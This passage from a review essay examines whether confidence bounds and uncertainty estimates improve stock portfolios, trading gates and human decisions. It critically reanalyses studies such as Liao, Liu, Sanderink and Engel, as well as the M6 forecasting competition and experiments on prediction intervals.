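The drawdowns improved far more than the Sharpe ratios. For the 500 largest firms, the maximum drawdown fell from 68% with point forecasts to 27% with 50% bounds. But the rule also shrinks every position, which an investor can do without a confidence interval by moving part of the original portfolio into cash.

The last column below estimates the largest drawdown from doing this, with enough cash to match the bounded portfolio's standard deviation. The low end of each range applies if the original 68% loss came all at once, and the high end if it came in many small steps.

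| Bounds | Standard deviation | Median share of zero weights | Largest drawdown | Drawdown from holding less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 0% | 68% | |
| 25% | 15.9% | 39% | 49% | 42–50% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 71% | 27% | 23–32% |
| 75% | 4.3% | 90% | 11% | 11–17% |

Holding less would explain nearly all of the reduction. The choice of stocks may have helped a little at the 75% level, but the ranges are too wide to be sure.

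The smaller positions leave some investors worse off. With a risk aversion of 5 and the 500 largest firms, the portfolio from point forecasts had a utility of 13.0% a year, while the one with 50% bounds had 8.9%, despite its higher Sharpe ratio. To benefit from that higher ratio, the investor would have had to multiply all positions by about 2.8. This would have raised utility to about 15.3%, but the largest drawdown would have been at least 60%, not much better than the 68% for the portfolio from point forecasts.

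If confidence bounds lead to better choices of stocks, they should raise the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which doesn't change when the portfolio is scaled up or down. A smaller drawdown is weak evidence of better stock picking unless the portfolios being compared have the same risk.

### Are the Sharpe gains larger than chance?

For monthly returns that are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio S is about

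√[(1 + S²/24) / years].

Even with 39 years of data, the standard error at S = 1.15 is 0.16. A 90% confidence interval for the original portfolio's ratio therefore runs from about 0.88 to 1.42, which includes the ratios of all three bounded portfolios of the 500 largest firms.

Comparing two portfolios over the same months is more precise, because much of the same chance variation affects both. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the gain from 1.15 to 1.24 is a little over one standard error, which is weak evidence. The gain from 1.16 to 1.46 for the 1,000 largest firms would be nearly four standard errors at the same correlation, and two if the correlation were 0.6. This gain is the largest of nine differences in the main table, so some of it is probably luck, but it is hard to dismiss altogether.

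Months like the one with the 39% gain also make the normal formula unreliable. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* derives the sampling error of a Sharpe ratio for GARCH returns and finds that it depends on both the volatility clustering and the heaviness of the tails. The usual square-root rule can fail if the tails are heavy enough.

Barendse and Cheng also point out that a conventional confidence interval takes the forecasts as given. Forecast error matters when estimating how well a trading rule would do with the true expected returns, and having many stocks doesn't necessarily make that error negligible. Their correction for this error widened some intervals substantially and narrowed others, and the strongest gains of buy-and-short portfolios over the market remained significant. The correction requires weights that change smoothly with the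 forecasts. The worst-case rule has a kink where a weight reaches zero, so the correction might need to be adapted for that rule.

Liao and colleagues deducted no trading costs. They limited this test to large firms, whose shares are cheap to trade, but the portfolios also short stocks and change every month. The bounds could reduce trading by removing small positions, or increase it if stocks near the threshold repeatedly enter and leave. With a standard deviation of 8.7%, the 0.09 gain for the 500 largest firms would disappear if trading costs reduced the bounded portfolio's annual return by about 0.8 percentage points more than that of a scaled-down version of the original.

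### Buying only the significant winners

Many mutual funds can't or don't sell short. For them, Liao and colleagues tested a simpler use of the standard errors. The manager considers only stocks whose expected excess return is significantly above zero, then buys equal amounts of the K stocks with the highest forecasts.

Testing thousands of stocks creates many false positives. If 3,000 stocks all had an expected excess return of zero, about 150 would pass a test at the 5% level. The manager therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the stocks that pass. It ranks the stocks from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a forecast at least as high as the stock's if its true expected excess return were zero. For a limit of 5%, it finds the last stock whose p-value is no higher than 0.05 × rank/3,000 and keeps every stock up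 to that point. If that is the 600th stock, with a p-value of 0.01, chance alone would give about 30 of the 3,000 stocks p-values that low, or 5% of the 600. But the limit holds only on average over possible histories, and because stocks share shocks, a large part of the 600 could be false positives together in an unlucky one.

Liao and colleagues compared this with buying the K stocks with the highest forecast returns, without a test, and with testing each stock's average past return instead of its forecast. The Sharpe ratios below are before trading costs and exclude firms in the bottom quarter by market value.

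| Stocks held (K) | Highest forecasts, no test | Significant past return | Significant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

The gains are larger than in most of the worst-case portfolios, and they can't come from holding cash if the manager is fully invested. With 100 stocks, the test raised the average excess return from 26.9% to 29.2% a year and cut the largest drawdown from 62% to 50%. Across all firms, including the smallest, the Sharpe ratio for 100 stocks rose from 1.37 to 1.51. The average return in this sample was 67% a year, but trading costs and hindsight in the choice of characteristics again make that level unrealistic. Liao and colleagues advise comparing the strategies only with one another.

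At K = 500, the tested portfolio returned 25.2% and the untested one 20.8%, but part of this difference may come from the tested portfolio holding fewer stocks with stronger forecasts. The tested portfolios with limits of 200 and 500 stocks had the same best month, a gain of 41.15%, and the same worst month, a loss of 28.83%, probably because fewer than 200 stocks passed the test in those months. If so, the tested portfolio held only a short list of stocks with strong forecasts, while the untested one had to include stocks down to the 500th-best forecast.

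This problem should be smaller with 100 stocks, but the test's advantage at that size disappears after adjusting for common factors. The tested portfolio had an alpha of 1.55% a month measured against the market alone, compared with 1.09% for the untested one. After adjusting for six factors (the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum), the alphas were 1.75% and 1.76%. So the test apparently moved the portfolio towards types of stock that investors could have chosen without it. With 200 stocks, the tested portfolio kept an advantage of 0.14 percentage points a month after the same adjustment.

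Selecting stocks by testing their average past return also gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the plain ranking, although the average return was lower. This filter favours less volatile stocks, because a volatile stock needs a higher past average to pass. With 100 stocks, the portfolio's standard deviation fell from 33.2% to 25.9%, close to the 26.7% of the portfolio chosen by testing the forecasts. Some of the benefit of testing the forecasts may therefore come from favouring less volatile stocks, not from information about the model's errors.

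### Ranking stocks by their bounds

Liu and colleagues rank stocks by the upper or lower bound of an interval around each forecast return, instead of by the forecast alone. A cautious investor can buy the stocks with the highest lower bounds and short those with the lowest upper bounds. This investor would buy a stock with a forecast of 0.9% ± 0.3% before one with 1% ± 0.8%, because the first has a lower bound of 0.6% and the second has one of 0.2%.

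Sorting US stocks by confidence bounds on their expected returns improved portfolio performance across a broad set of machine-learning models, especially flexible ones. The gains came mainly from lower volatility and depended on differences in uncertainty between stocks, not on month-to-month changes in overall uncertainty.

The gains also persisted when Liu and colleagues built the bounds from partial or misspecified information. This helps investors, who never have perfect bounds, but it raises doubts about why the method works. In a small retest, Sanderink (2026) found that the best adjustment was close to zero. According to that paper, *When Alpha Breaks*, the bounds come from quantiles of recent forecast errors. These errors are almost entirely outcome noise, so an interval made from them is closer to a prediction interval than to a confidence interval for the expected return. It is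 wide for any volatile stock, however well the model has estimated the stock's average return.

If an investor ranked stocks by the lower ends of full-width intervals, the forecasts would barely affect the ranking. For a stock with a forecast of 2% and a standard deviation of 8%, the lower end of a 90% interval is −11.2%. For a stock with a forecast of zero and a standard deviation of 4%, it is −6.6%, so the stock with no expected gain ranks higher. If the investor subtracts only a tenth of the half-width from each forecast, the scores are 0.68% and −0.66%, and the first stock ranks higher. The gap between the two stocks is still smaller than the 2 points between their forecasts, because the first stock is more volatile.

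Choosing stocks by confidence bounds may work partly by penalizing volatile stocks. That would explain both the lower portfolio volatility and the success of misspecified bounds, since even a crude interval tends to be wider for a volatile stock. Wu, Yan and Ma also raised Sharpe ratios by sorting stocks on predicted volatility and then on predicted return, without estimating model uncertainty. Researchers could test this explanation directly by ranking stocks by the forecast minus a multiple of past volatility, then checking whether using a confidence interval for the expected return improves on that ranking.

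## Should a model trade less when it is unsure of itself?

Ranking stocks by their bounds changes which stocks an investor holds. An investor can also use uncertainty to decide how much to trade. Three common rules are to shrink every position as its uncertainty grows, to cap only the most uncertain positions, and to stop trading until the model looks reliable again.

An investor with 20 equal positions could instead size each one in inverse proportion to its uncertainty, so a stock twice as uncertain as another would get half as much money. A cap might cut the three most uncertain positions by 30% and leave the other 17 alone, which would reduce the total invested by only 4.5%. Stopping the strategy would move all the money into cash.

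### The option to decline

A model that stops trading when it is unsure is using a form of the reject option, which lets a classification model decline to answer. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) traces this option to a 1970 rule by C. K. Chow that depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of declining. Suppose a mistake costs $100 and passing the case to a human expert costs $10. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if (1 − p) × $100 is less than $10, so p must be above 90%.

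The bar is much lower in trading. Suppose a stock is about to move 4% up or down, and a trade costs 0.2%. The expected profit from betting on the model's forecast is

(2p − 1) × 4% − 0.2%,

which is positive whenever p is above 52.5%. A risk-neutral investor should therefore trade on a model that is wrong 47% of the time. A risk-averse investor would bet less but would still bet something. A wide prediction interval is a reason for a smaller position, but the case for stopping depends on doubt about whether the model still has any edge over trading costs.

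### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Sanderink tested all three rules on a machine-learning model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The strategy buys the top ten and shorts the bottom ten. The data run from February 2016 to February 2025. The last 14 months are a holdout, a period for testing rules fixed on earlier data.

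A second model learns to predict the first one's errors. The error for each stock is the distance between its forecast rank and its actual rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stock forecast to finish at the 90th percentile that finishes at the 40th has an error of 0.5. The second model predicts this error from 11 inputs, including the stock's place in the ranking, its volatility and the state of the market. Sanderink then subtracts an estimate of unavoidable noise, based on the smallest errors of recent months, and treats the remainder as model uncertainty.

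The noise estimate is the same for every stock on a given day, so the ranking of stocks depends only on their total predicted error. The ranking therefore doesn't separate stocks with noisy returns from stocks the model has learned poorly.

In the holdout, actual errors rose steadily from the fifth of stocks with the lowest predicted uncertainty to the fifth with the highest. Sanderink takes this as strong evidence that the second model works, but a ranking made at random would give nearly the same pattern. A stock in the middle of the ranking can be wrong by at most 0.5, while one at the top can be wrong by 1. If the forecast rank r has no relation to the outcome, the average error is

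¼ + (r − ½)²,

which is 0.25 in the middle and 0.45 at the 95th percentile.

| Fifth of stocks | Average error in the holdout, sorted by predicted uncertainty | Average error of a random ranking, sorted by distance from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Second | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Third | 0.308 | 0.313 |
| Fourth | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Highest | 0.427 | 0.453 |

When stocks are ranked at random, the rank correlation between a stock's error and its forecast's distance from the middle of the ranking is 0.25. The second model's uncertainty correlated with actual errors at 0.14 overall and 0.19 in the holdout, so an investor might have predicted the errors better from how extreme each forecast was.

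In a follow-up paper, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) tried to rule out this explanation. Adjusting for rank lowered the correlation between predicted and actual errors only from 0.186 to 0.178. But the adjustment used a curve that can only rise with rank, so it could not remove a pattern that is high at both ends of the ranking.

### Why shrinking positions can backfire

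The strategy trades only the stocks at the two ends of the ranking, whose forecasts are also the most uncertain. Across 1,865 trading days, the median correlation between a stock's uncertainty and the strength of its signal was 0.616. Dividing each position by its uncertainty therefore shifts money away from the stocks with the strongest signals. When Sanderink applied this rule to an alternative ranking model, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.43.

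This problem comes from measuring errors in ranks, so it need not affect models that forecast returns directly. Sanderink describes shrinking as successful for those models, citing a 2021 study by Spears, Zohren and Roberts. They traded Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on short-term dollar interest rates, and sized each trade according to the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network.

The table compares rules for the stock strategy. Every row except the first includes a trading gate, which moves the strategy into cash when its recent forecasts have failed. "Adjusted uncertainty" is the part of the uncertainty that signal strength does not explain.

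| Rule | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Sharpe ratio, holdout | Drawdown, March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal positions | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| Gate, equal positions | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate, sorting by bounds | 1.933 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate, sizing by volatility | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, shrinking by adjusted uncertainty | 1.987 | 0.953 | 6.0% |
| Gate, sizing by volatility, cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

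The cap reduces a position by 30% if the position's uncertainty is among the highest 15% that day. It made almost no difference over the whole period but appeared to help in the holdout. The holdout figures come from only five complete months of returns, so each has a standard error of about 1.6, which is too large to show which rule is best.

The evidence against shrinking is also inconsistent. In the table, shrinking by adjusted uncertainty does slightly better than the cap. The text of Sanderink's first paper gives different Sharpe ratios. There, shrinking had 0.810 overall and −0.450 in the holdout, while the cap had 0.884 and 0.316. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

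Sorting stocks by bounds improved portfolios in Liu and colleagues' tests, but in Sanderink's test it added 0.005 to the Sharpe ratio overall and nothing in the holdout. Sanderink's test was not a close replication. It used the second model's uncertainty instead of quantiles of past errors, and added it to the scores of stocks to buy, so the rule favoured uncertain stocks. The multiplier on the uncertainty that worked best on the earlier data was only 0.05, which left the ranking almost unchanged.

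### Better intervals, same returns

Sanderink also used conformal prediction to build 90% intervals for the ranking errors. Intervals of equal width covered 98% of errors for the third of stocks with the lowest uncertainty but only 78% for the third with the highest. Scaling the widths by the second model's uncertainty, using only information available at the time, changed these figures to 92% and 88%. This much more even coverage made the intervals better by the usual standard.

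Sanderink then tested eight pre-registered ways of trading on the interval widths and related measures of uncertainty. They included holding less of the riskier stocks, cutting all positions in times of stress, and staying out of stocks whose signal was weak relative to its uncertainty. None produced a statistically significant improvement. The best was the last, which raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.23. Nearly all of that gain came from the strength of the signal, not the width of the interval.

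The test had only 15 separate out-of-sample months, and the result is consistent with a gain of 0.2, which many investors would want. It still shows that more even coverage does not guarantee better returns. The cap depends only on how the stocks rank by uncertainty, which scaling the intervals does not change.

### What per-stock uncertainty can't reveal

If the second model can identify unreliable forecasts, a high average uncertainty across all stocks might show that the whole strategy has stopped working. Sanderink proves that this check fails when the relationship between inputs and returns changes but the inputs look the same.

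Suppose the model has learned that last year's winning stocks tend to keep rising, and then such stocks start to fall. The winners' past returns and volatility look the same as before. The second model calculates uncertainty from such inputs alone, so its estimates stay the same, as does any summary of them, such as their average or spread.

When the inputs do change, the theorem limits how well a detector can tell a normal period from a broken one:

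balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates in the two kinds of period. The number δ is the largest difference, between the two kinds of period, in the probability of any event involving the inputs. If the inputs have the same distribution in both, δ is zero and the detector can do no better than a coin toss. If δ is 0.1, its balanced accuracy can be at most 55%.

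The proof is short because numbers calculated from the inputs cannot differ more between the two periods than the inputs do. Sanderink acknowledges that researchers who study changing data streams already knew the basic idea. The limit also applies to disagreement between the members of an ensemble, as long as nobody retrains them, because their forecasts depend only on the inputs. It does not apply to adaptive conformal inference, which updates the intervals after each outcome.

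Sanderink's experiment with photographs illustrates the difference. It used 95 batches of 10,000 images, distorted in various ways, and measured how well the average predicted error identified batches that a classifier handled badly. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen bad batch has a higher average than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.955 for the distorted images. When the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, it was exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. For the stock model, the average predicted error scored about 0.55 at identifying days when the ranking failed.

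The theorem doesn't show how often markets change in this hidden way. Sanderink counted 39 breakdowns of the stock model, 23 of them with no unusual shift in the inputs beforehand, but another measure of shift could give a different split.

Realised returns can reveal a hidden change, but only after a delay, because a 20-day forecast can't be fully checked until 20 trading days have passed. Sanderink shortened the wait by checking each forecast against the first five days of returns. In the data up to 2023, this detected 10 of 21 hidden breakdowns, while checking against the full 20 days detected five, with a similar rate of false alarms. When both methods detected a breakdown, the five-day check typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

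### The price of a trading gate

The gate averages the rank correlation between past forecasts and the returns that followed, giving recent results more weight, then subtracts small amounts for unusual inputs and for disagreement with another ranking model. If the result is too low, the strategy holds cash, as it did on 47% of days.

Sanderink compared the gate with a rule based on the VIX volatility index. The gate scored 0.721 at telling good days from bad ones, using the same kind of score as in the image experiment, and the VIX rule scored 0.449. In the holdout, they scored 0.750 and 0.504. The VIX data look doubtful because they place the index near the top of its one-year range in the first half of 2023, when it was well below its 2022 highs. If the scale is reversed, the VIX rule's overall score would be 0.551, still well below the gate's.

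The gate's headline score overstates its skill, because the test counts a day as "good" when the latest completed forecasts turned out well, and the gate's average already includes those results. For forecasts made on the day itself, the score was only 0.523. Sanderink accepts that the headline figure mainly measures persistence. The gate also reacts late. It stayed open until April 2024, although the forecasts were already failing in March, with a rank correlation of −0.11.

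The strategy performed worse with the gate. The full system, with the gate, volatility sizing and the cap, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.877, compared with 2.730 for the strategy with no gate. In the holdout, the ratios were 0.925 with the gate and 1.650 without it. The drawdown in the spring and summer of 2024 shrank, but only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

Some of this drop in performance is unavoidable, because a profitable strategy earns nothing while it is in cash. Skipping 47% of months at random would have reduced the Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to about 1.74. With the gate alone, it was 1.93. The standard error of such a ratio over 90 months is about 0.4, so the gate was not clearly better than chance at choosing when to trade.

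One reason may be that the gate is based on how well the model ranks all the stocks, while the strategy trades only 20 of them. In the holdout, the average rank correlation fell from 0.072 to 0.010, yet the ungated strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 over the full 14 months, helped by a 64% gain in one month. Sanderink suggests that a firm with several strategies could move the money to another strategy instead of holding cash. That could reduce the cost of stopping, but the papers don't test it.

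These trading results come from one author and one small group of stocks. Sanderink also chose the list of AI-related companies knowing which ones had become important, which probably inflates the returns of every version of the strategy. In the holdout, the ranking model's median rank correlation was 0.017, below the 0.04 required to pass. These problems weaken the comparisons between trading rules but don't affect the theorem.

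### Falling back on a safe portfolio

An investor who ignores a forecast can stay invested instead of holding cash. In MohammadpourAzari and colleagues' system, the fallback is a portfolio that is fully invested in stocks but doesn't use the forecasts. The system can also follow the forecasts or trade against them. It tracks how each of the three choices would have performed over successive five-day periods, and moves money back to the fallback portfolio when the evidence for the other two is weak. A separate rule limits how much of the account the forecasts can affect.

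The researchers developed the system on 24 stocks and decided in advance to trade against the forecasts in a test on 82 others. This strategy failed to beat an equal-weighted portfolio. They then found that following the same forecasts would not have worked either. With the controller they examined after that test, the protected account stayed within 0.159% of the safe benchmark throughout.

Abstaining therefore kept the losses from a useless signal small, although the limit on the account guaranteed part of that protection. The researchers do not claim that abstaining improved returns. The system also learns from realised results rather than from the forecasting model's intervals, so it may detect hidden changes of the kind in Sanderink's theorem.

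### Dropping factors and timing purchases

Studies that use uncertainty to choose between investments or dates have more favourable results. Engel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Conditional Autoencoders for Portfolio Optimization via Uncertainty-Aware Factor Selection*, used a neural network to turn the characteristics of the 2,000 largest US stocks into 50 factor portfolios. They forecast each factor's return for the next month, along with several quantiles, and measured uncertainty by the average distance of the quantiles from the central forecast. They then dropped the most uncertain factors and built a portfolio from the rest, using past performance to choose how many to keep.

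The cleanest comparison uses historical averages as forecasts. Over 2000–2024, selection raised the Sharpe ratio before costs from 1.714 with all 50 factors to 1.924 and reduced the largest drawdown from 18% to 12%. If the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the 0.21 gain in Sharpe ratio would be a little over two standard errors. Selection with forecasts from Amazon's pretrained Chronos model gave a ratio of 1.872, and selection with quantile trees gave 1.700, slightly worse than using all 50 factors. The paper also reports ratios as high as 1.973 for a fixed number of factors, but choosing that number required hindsight.

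For the historical averages, a factor's uncertainty depends on how widely its past returns varied, so the rule mostly drops volatile factors. Engel and colleagues did not compare the rule with dropping the most volatile factors directly, so the forecast intervals may have added nothing beyond that simpler rule. The investor also doesn't trade less, because the portfolio keeps the same total size after the selection.

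Lyu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Timing is Important*, studied how a company can pay as little as possible when it must buy a fixed amount of an asset by a deadline. Their system forecasts the price at each future time and uses conformal prediction to measure each forecast's uncertainty. It then looks for the cheapest schedule whose average uncertainty, weighted by the amount bought at each time, does not exceed a limit. Suppose the uncertainties at three times are 1, 2 and 3, and the limit is 2. The company could not buy everything at the third time, even if that forecast price were the lowest, but it could buy half at the first time and half at the third.

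In a live test on Tencent's cross-border payments, the system's regret (its extra cost compared with perfect foresight) was 8.4% lower than that of Tencent's existing method. The system's forecasting model was also trained to reduce the cost of the final decision instead of the forecast error, so the 8.4% reflects both changes.

The studies in the table use different definitions of success. Among the tests that changed only the use of uncertainty, Engel and colleagues' comparison with historical averages provides the strongest evidence of a gain.

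| Study | What uncertainty decides | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderink, gate | Whether to trade | Same strategy without a gate | Sharpe ratio 1.93 against 2.73 |
| Sanderink, cap | Size of the most uncertain positions | Gate with volatility sizing | Sharpe ratio 1.88 against 1.89 |
| MohammadpourAzari and colleagues | Whether to use the forecasts | Safe stock portfolio | Wealth within 0.159% of the baseline |
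| Engel and colleagues | Which factors to hold | All 50 factors | Sharpe ratio 1.92 against 1.71 |
| Lyu and colleagues | When to buy | Tencent's existing method | Regret 8.4% lower, partly from different training |

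## Do people turn probability forecasts into better investments?

In most of the tests so far, a fixed rule turned the forecasts into positions. Many investors decide for themselves, and they may ignore or misread a forecast. The M6 competition, which ran live from March 2022 to February 2023, provides a large public record of such decisions (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Teams competed for $300,000 in prizes by forecasting and investing in the same 100 assets: 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs).

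### How the competition scored a forecast

In each of twelve four-week rounds, a team submitted six numbers for every asset. Five were the probabilities that the asset's return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest. The sixth was the asset's portfolio weight, with a negative number for a short position. The sizes of the weights had to add up to between 25% and 100%.

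To calculate the ranked probability score, let Fⱼ be the forecast probability that the asset finishes in fifth j or lower, and let Oⱼ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score, where lower is better, is

RPS = ⅕ × Σⱼ (Oⱼ − Fⱼ)².

Suppose a team gives an asset probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 30%, from the lowest fifth to the highest. The cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. If the asset finishes in the highest fifth, the score is

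(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 0²) / 5 = 0.168.

A team that assigned a 20% probability to each fifth would have scored 0.24. If the asset had finished in the lowest fifth instead, the first team would have scored 0.328 and the second would still have scored 0.24.

Equal probabilities score 0.24 for an asset in either extreme fifth, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 for one in the middle. Because 20 assets finish in each fifth, the average is always 0.16, which the organisers used as the forecasting benchmark. Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, calculates that a team naming one fifth at random with certainty would do much worse, averaging 0.32.

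The organisers judged each portfolio by its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. The benchmark portfolio was split equally among all 100 assets and gained 0.5% over the year.

### Good forecasters and good investors

Of the 163 teams ranked over the full year, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 11 teams would be expected to beat both (38 × 47 / 163). None of those that did improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%.

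Across the 138 teams that submitted original forecasts, the correlation between the forecasting score (lower is better) and the risk-adjusted return was 0.04. Among the top fifth of teams, it was 0.7. Makridakis and colleagues interpret this as a weak link between accurate forecasts and efficient portfolios. But they picked the top fifth by averaging each team's ranks in the two contests, which by itself creates a negative correlation between the ranks. For example, a team with an average rank of 30 that came 55th in one contest must have come 5th in the other, so within the selected group a poor result in one contest tends to go with a good result in the other. If the ranks were unrelated in the whole field, their correlation in the top fifth would be about −0.5.

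Lower forecasting scores are better, so a positive correlation between the raw scores would mean that the less accurate teams in the top fifth had higher risk-adjusted returns. In that case, the way the teams were selected could account for most of the 0.7 correlation. If the researchers reversed the forecasting score first, the correlation would mean that the more accurate teams had higher returns, and that this relationship was strong enough to outweigh the effect of selection. It would still be based on about 28 teams chosen after the results were known, and the correlation was only 0.12 among the top 5% (about seven teams).

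The link is weak partly because many teams did not base their portfolios on their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues inferred from each portfolio the ranking of assets that would have justified it, then compared this with the ranking the team had submitted. The correlation averaged 0.32 and was −0.02 or lower in a quarter of cases. The 15 best investors also put no more money into the assets they forecast accurately than into the others.

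Overconfidence was also common. Even among the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark, outcomes that teams gave a probability above about 30% happened less often than forecast, and the gap widened as the forecast probability rose.

### A better score with nothing to trade on

Vilar came fifth overall, and his entry suggests another reason why accuracy did not lead to profit. He calculated how often stocks and ETFs had finished in each fifth of the ranking, and averaged these frequencies with each asset's own record. Stocks are generally more volatile than ETFs, so they finish more often in both the highest and the lowest fifth. His score was 0.1573, close to the winning 0.1565.

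A forecaster can get nearly the same score without any view on which assets will do well. Suppose that each stock has a 28% chance of finishing in the highest fifth and a 28% chance of finishing in the lowest, that each ETF has a 12% chance of each, and that the three middle fifths are equally likely for any given asset. A forecaster who knows these probabilities would average a score of 0.157, or 1.8% better than the benchmark. Yet every asset has the same expected rank, so an investor could not use that rank to choose between them.

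Vilar calls forecasting performance of this kind "largely non-actionable". The spread could help an investor decide how large a position to take, but in the mean-variance formula the expected return determines whether to buy or short. Vilar chose his portfolio by a separate rule: he bought stocks that had done well over 120 trading days, left out those with the strongest last 40 days, and later added short positions in ETFs. With this portfolio he finished 36th in the investment contest, compared with eighth in forecasting.

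### Luck and the pursuit of prizes

Even if every team had used its forecasts, a correlation near zero would be weak evidence that forecasting doesn't help investment. With 138 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.13 to 0.21. Luck in the investment results would also obscure much of any real relationship.

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, found that luck could explain the whole range of those results. He tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio and got a p-value of 0.926, which is no evidence of differences in skill. But one year of results is enough to detect only very large differences. In his simulations, a team with nearly twice the market's expected risk-adjusted return had only a 15% chance of finishing in the top ten of 163.

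The prizes also gave teams a reason to choose portfolios unlike those of other teams. About three quarters of the average portfolio was in long positions, so a team that held the market would usually finish in the middle. In Staněk's simulations, the market portfolio had more than twice the expected risk-adjusted return of a random mixture of long and short positions, but a 2.4% chance of reaching the top ten, against 6.1% for the random mixture. A strategy designed to win first prize had a negative expected return but three times the random mixture's chance of winning (1.9% against 0.6%), and it finished near the bottom unusually often.

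In the real results, teams with many short positions were also overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Of the 25 top-five places over the four quarters and the full year, only one went to a team with an above-median share of long positions.

Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, generated 1,000 random portfolios of ten assets with both long and short positions, and some had Sharpe ratios as extreme as the winners'. In another simulation, an investor who put $100 into the previous month's ten best teams, switching every month, finished with $87.46, while one who chose the ten worst finished with $106.95. When they compared the teams with seven market indices, 12 of the 163 had a statistically significant alpha, about four more than expected by chance, and 11 of the 12 were negative. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that every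 alpha was zero, so the teams may not have been equally skilled, but there was little sign of reliable outperformance.

Schneider and colleagues point out that professional managers want to collect fees for many years and can lose their clients after one large loss. An M6 team, by contrast, risked no money and could win a prize with one extreme result. The organisers also awarded separate prizes for forecasting and investing, so a team could concentrate on just one.

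Many teams also lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 sent a new submission in every round, and 39 never changed their first. The organisers carried old submissions forward, so some of the comparisons are between outdated forecasts and outdated portfolios. Frequent updating was not enough to succeed. In *Unraveling the effect of engagement and consistency*, Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues (2025) conclude that steady monthly performance mattered more than engagement, although they found many cases in which regular updates and luck helped.

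M6 therefore shows that people can produce probability forecasts and then largely ignore them. It can't show whether probabilities are more useful than point forecasts, because every team had to give probabilities. Researchers would need to give some people a point forecast and others an interval, then ask both groups to make the same decision.

### The same decision with a point or an interval

Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, ran such an experiment on production decisions instead of investments. Participants decided how much of each product to make for the following week. For some, each unit too few cost twice as much as each unit too many, and for others the reverse was true. They received a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval. The intervals did not improve their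 decisions and made people less likely to adjust production properly for the difference in costs.

The calculation is harder than it looks because the chart does not mark the best amount. When shortages cost twice as much as surpluses, the baker's formula gives the two-thirds quantile of demand as the best amount. If demand is normally distributed, this quantile is 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, while the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.96 above it. The best amount is therefore about a fifth of the way from the centre of the interval to its upper end.

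| Amount produced | Expected cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
| Mean demand | 10% |
| Upper end of the 50% interval | 3% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 82% |

Someone who ignores the interval and produces the mean loses fairly little, far less than someone who treats the upper end of the 95% interval as the safe choice. With these costs, an interval modestly helps people who can find the right quantile but could lead others into a large mistake.

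People are also poor at judging how widely outcomes will vary. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students 20 weeks of simulated demand for six products. The students made a point forecast for each product and stated their confidence that demand would be within 5% of it. When they had no further information, their stated confidence implied a standard deviation of about 5 units, whether the true figure was 12.5 or 25. A commercial forecasting program's estimates were within about 3 units of the true figure in both cases.

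Some of the students also read a best-case and a worst-case story about each product, which might have made them more aware of the uncertainty. They were just as overconfident as the students who didn't read the stories, and their point forecasts were worse, with an average error of about 24 units compared with 16.9. Their production decisions were also further from the best ones. They seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest week's demand and discounted the other. The stories gave no probabilities, so the result may not carry over to prediction intervals.

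Investors may like forecasts that give a range without investing any better because of them. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) ran three experiments on attitudes to forecasts of company earnings. Participants most liked slightly imprecise forecasts, and their preference fell as the range widened. The experiments measured how people evaluated forecasts, not how well they invested. A well-calibrated 90% interval for a single stock's monthly return can easily be 26 percentage points wide, so a forecaster who wants to please investors has a reason to give one that is too narrow.

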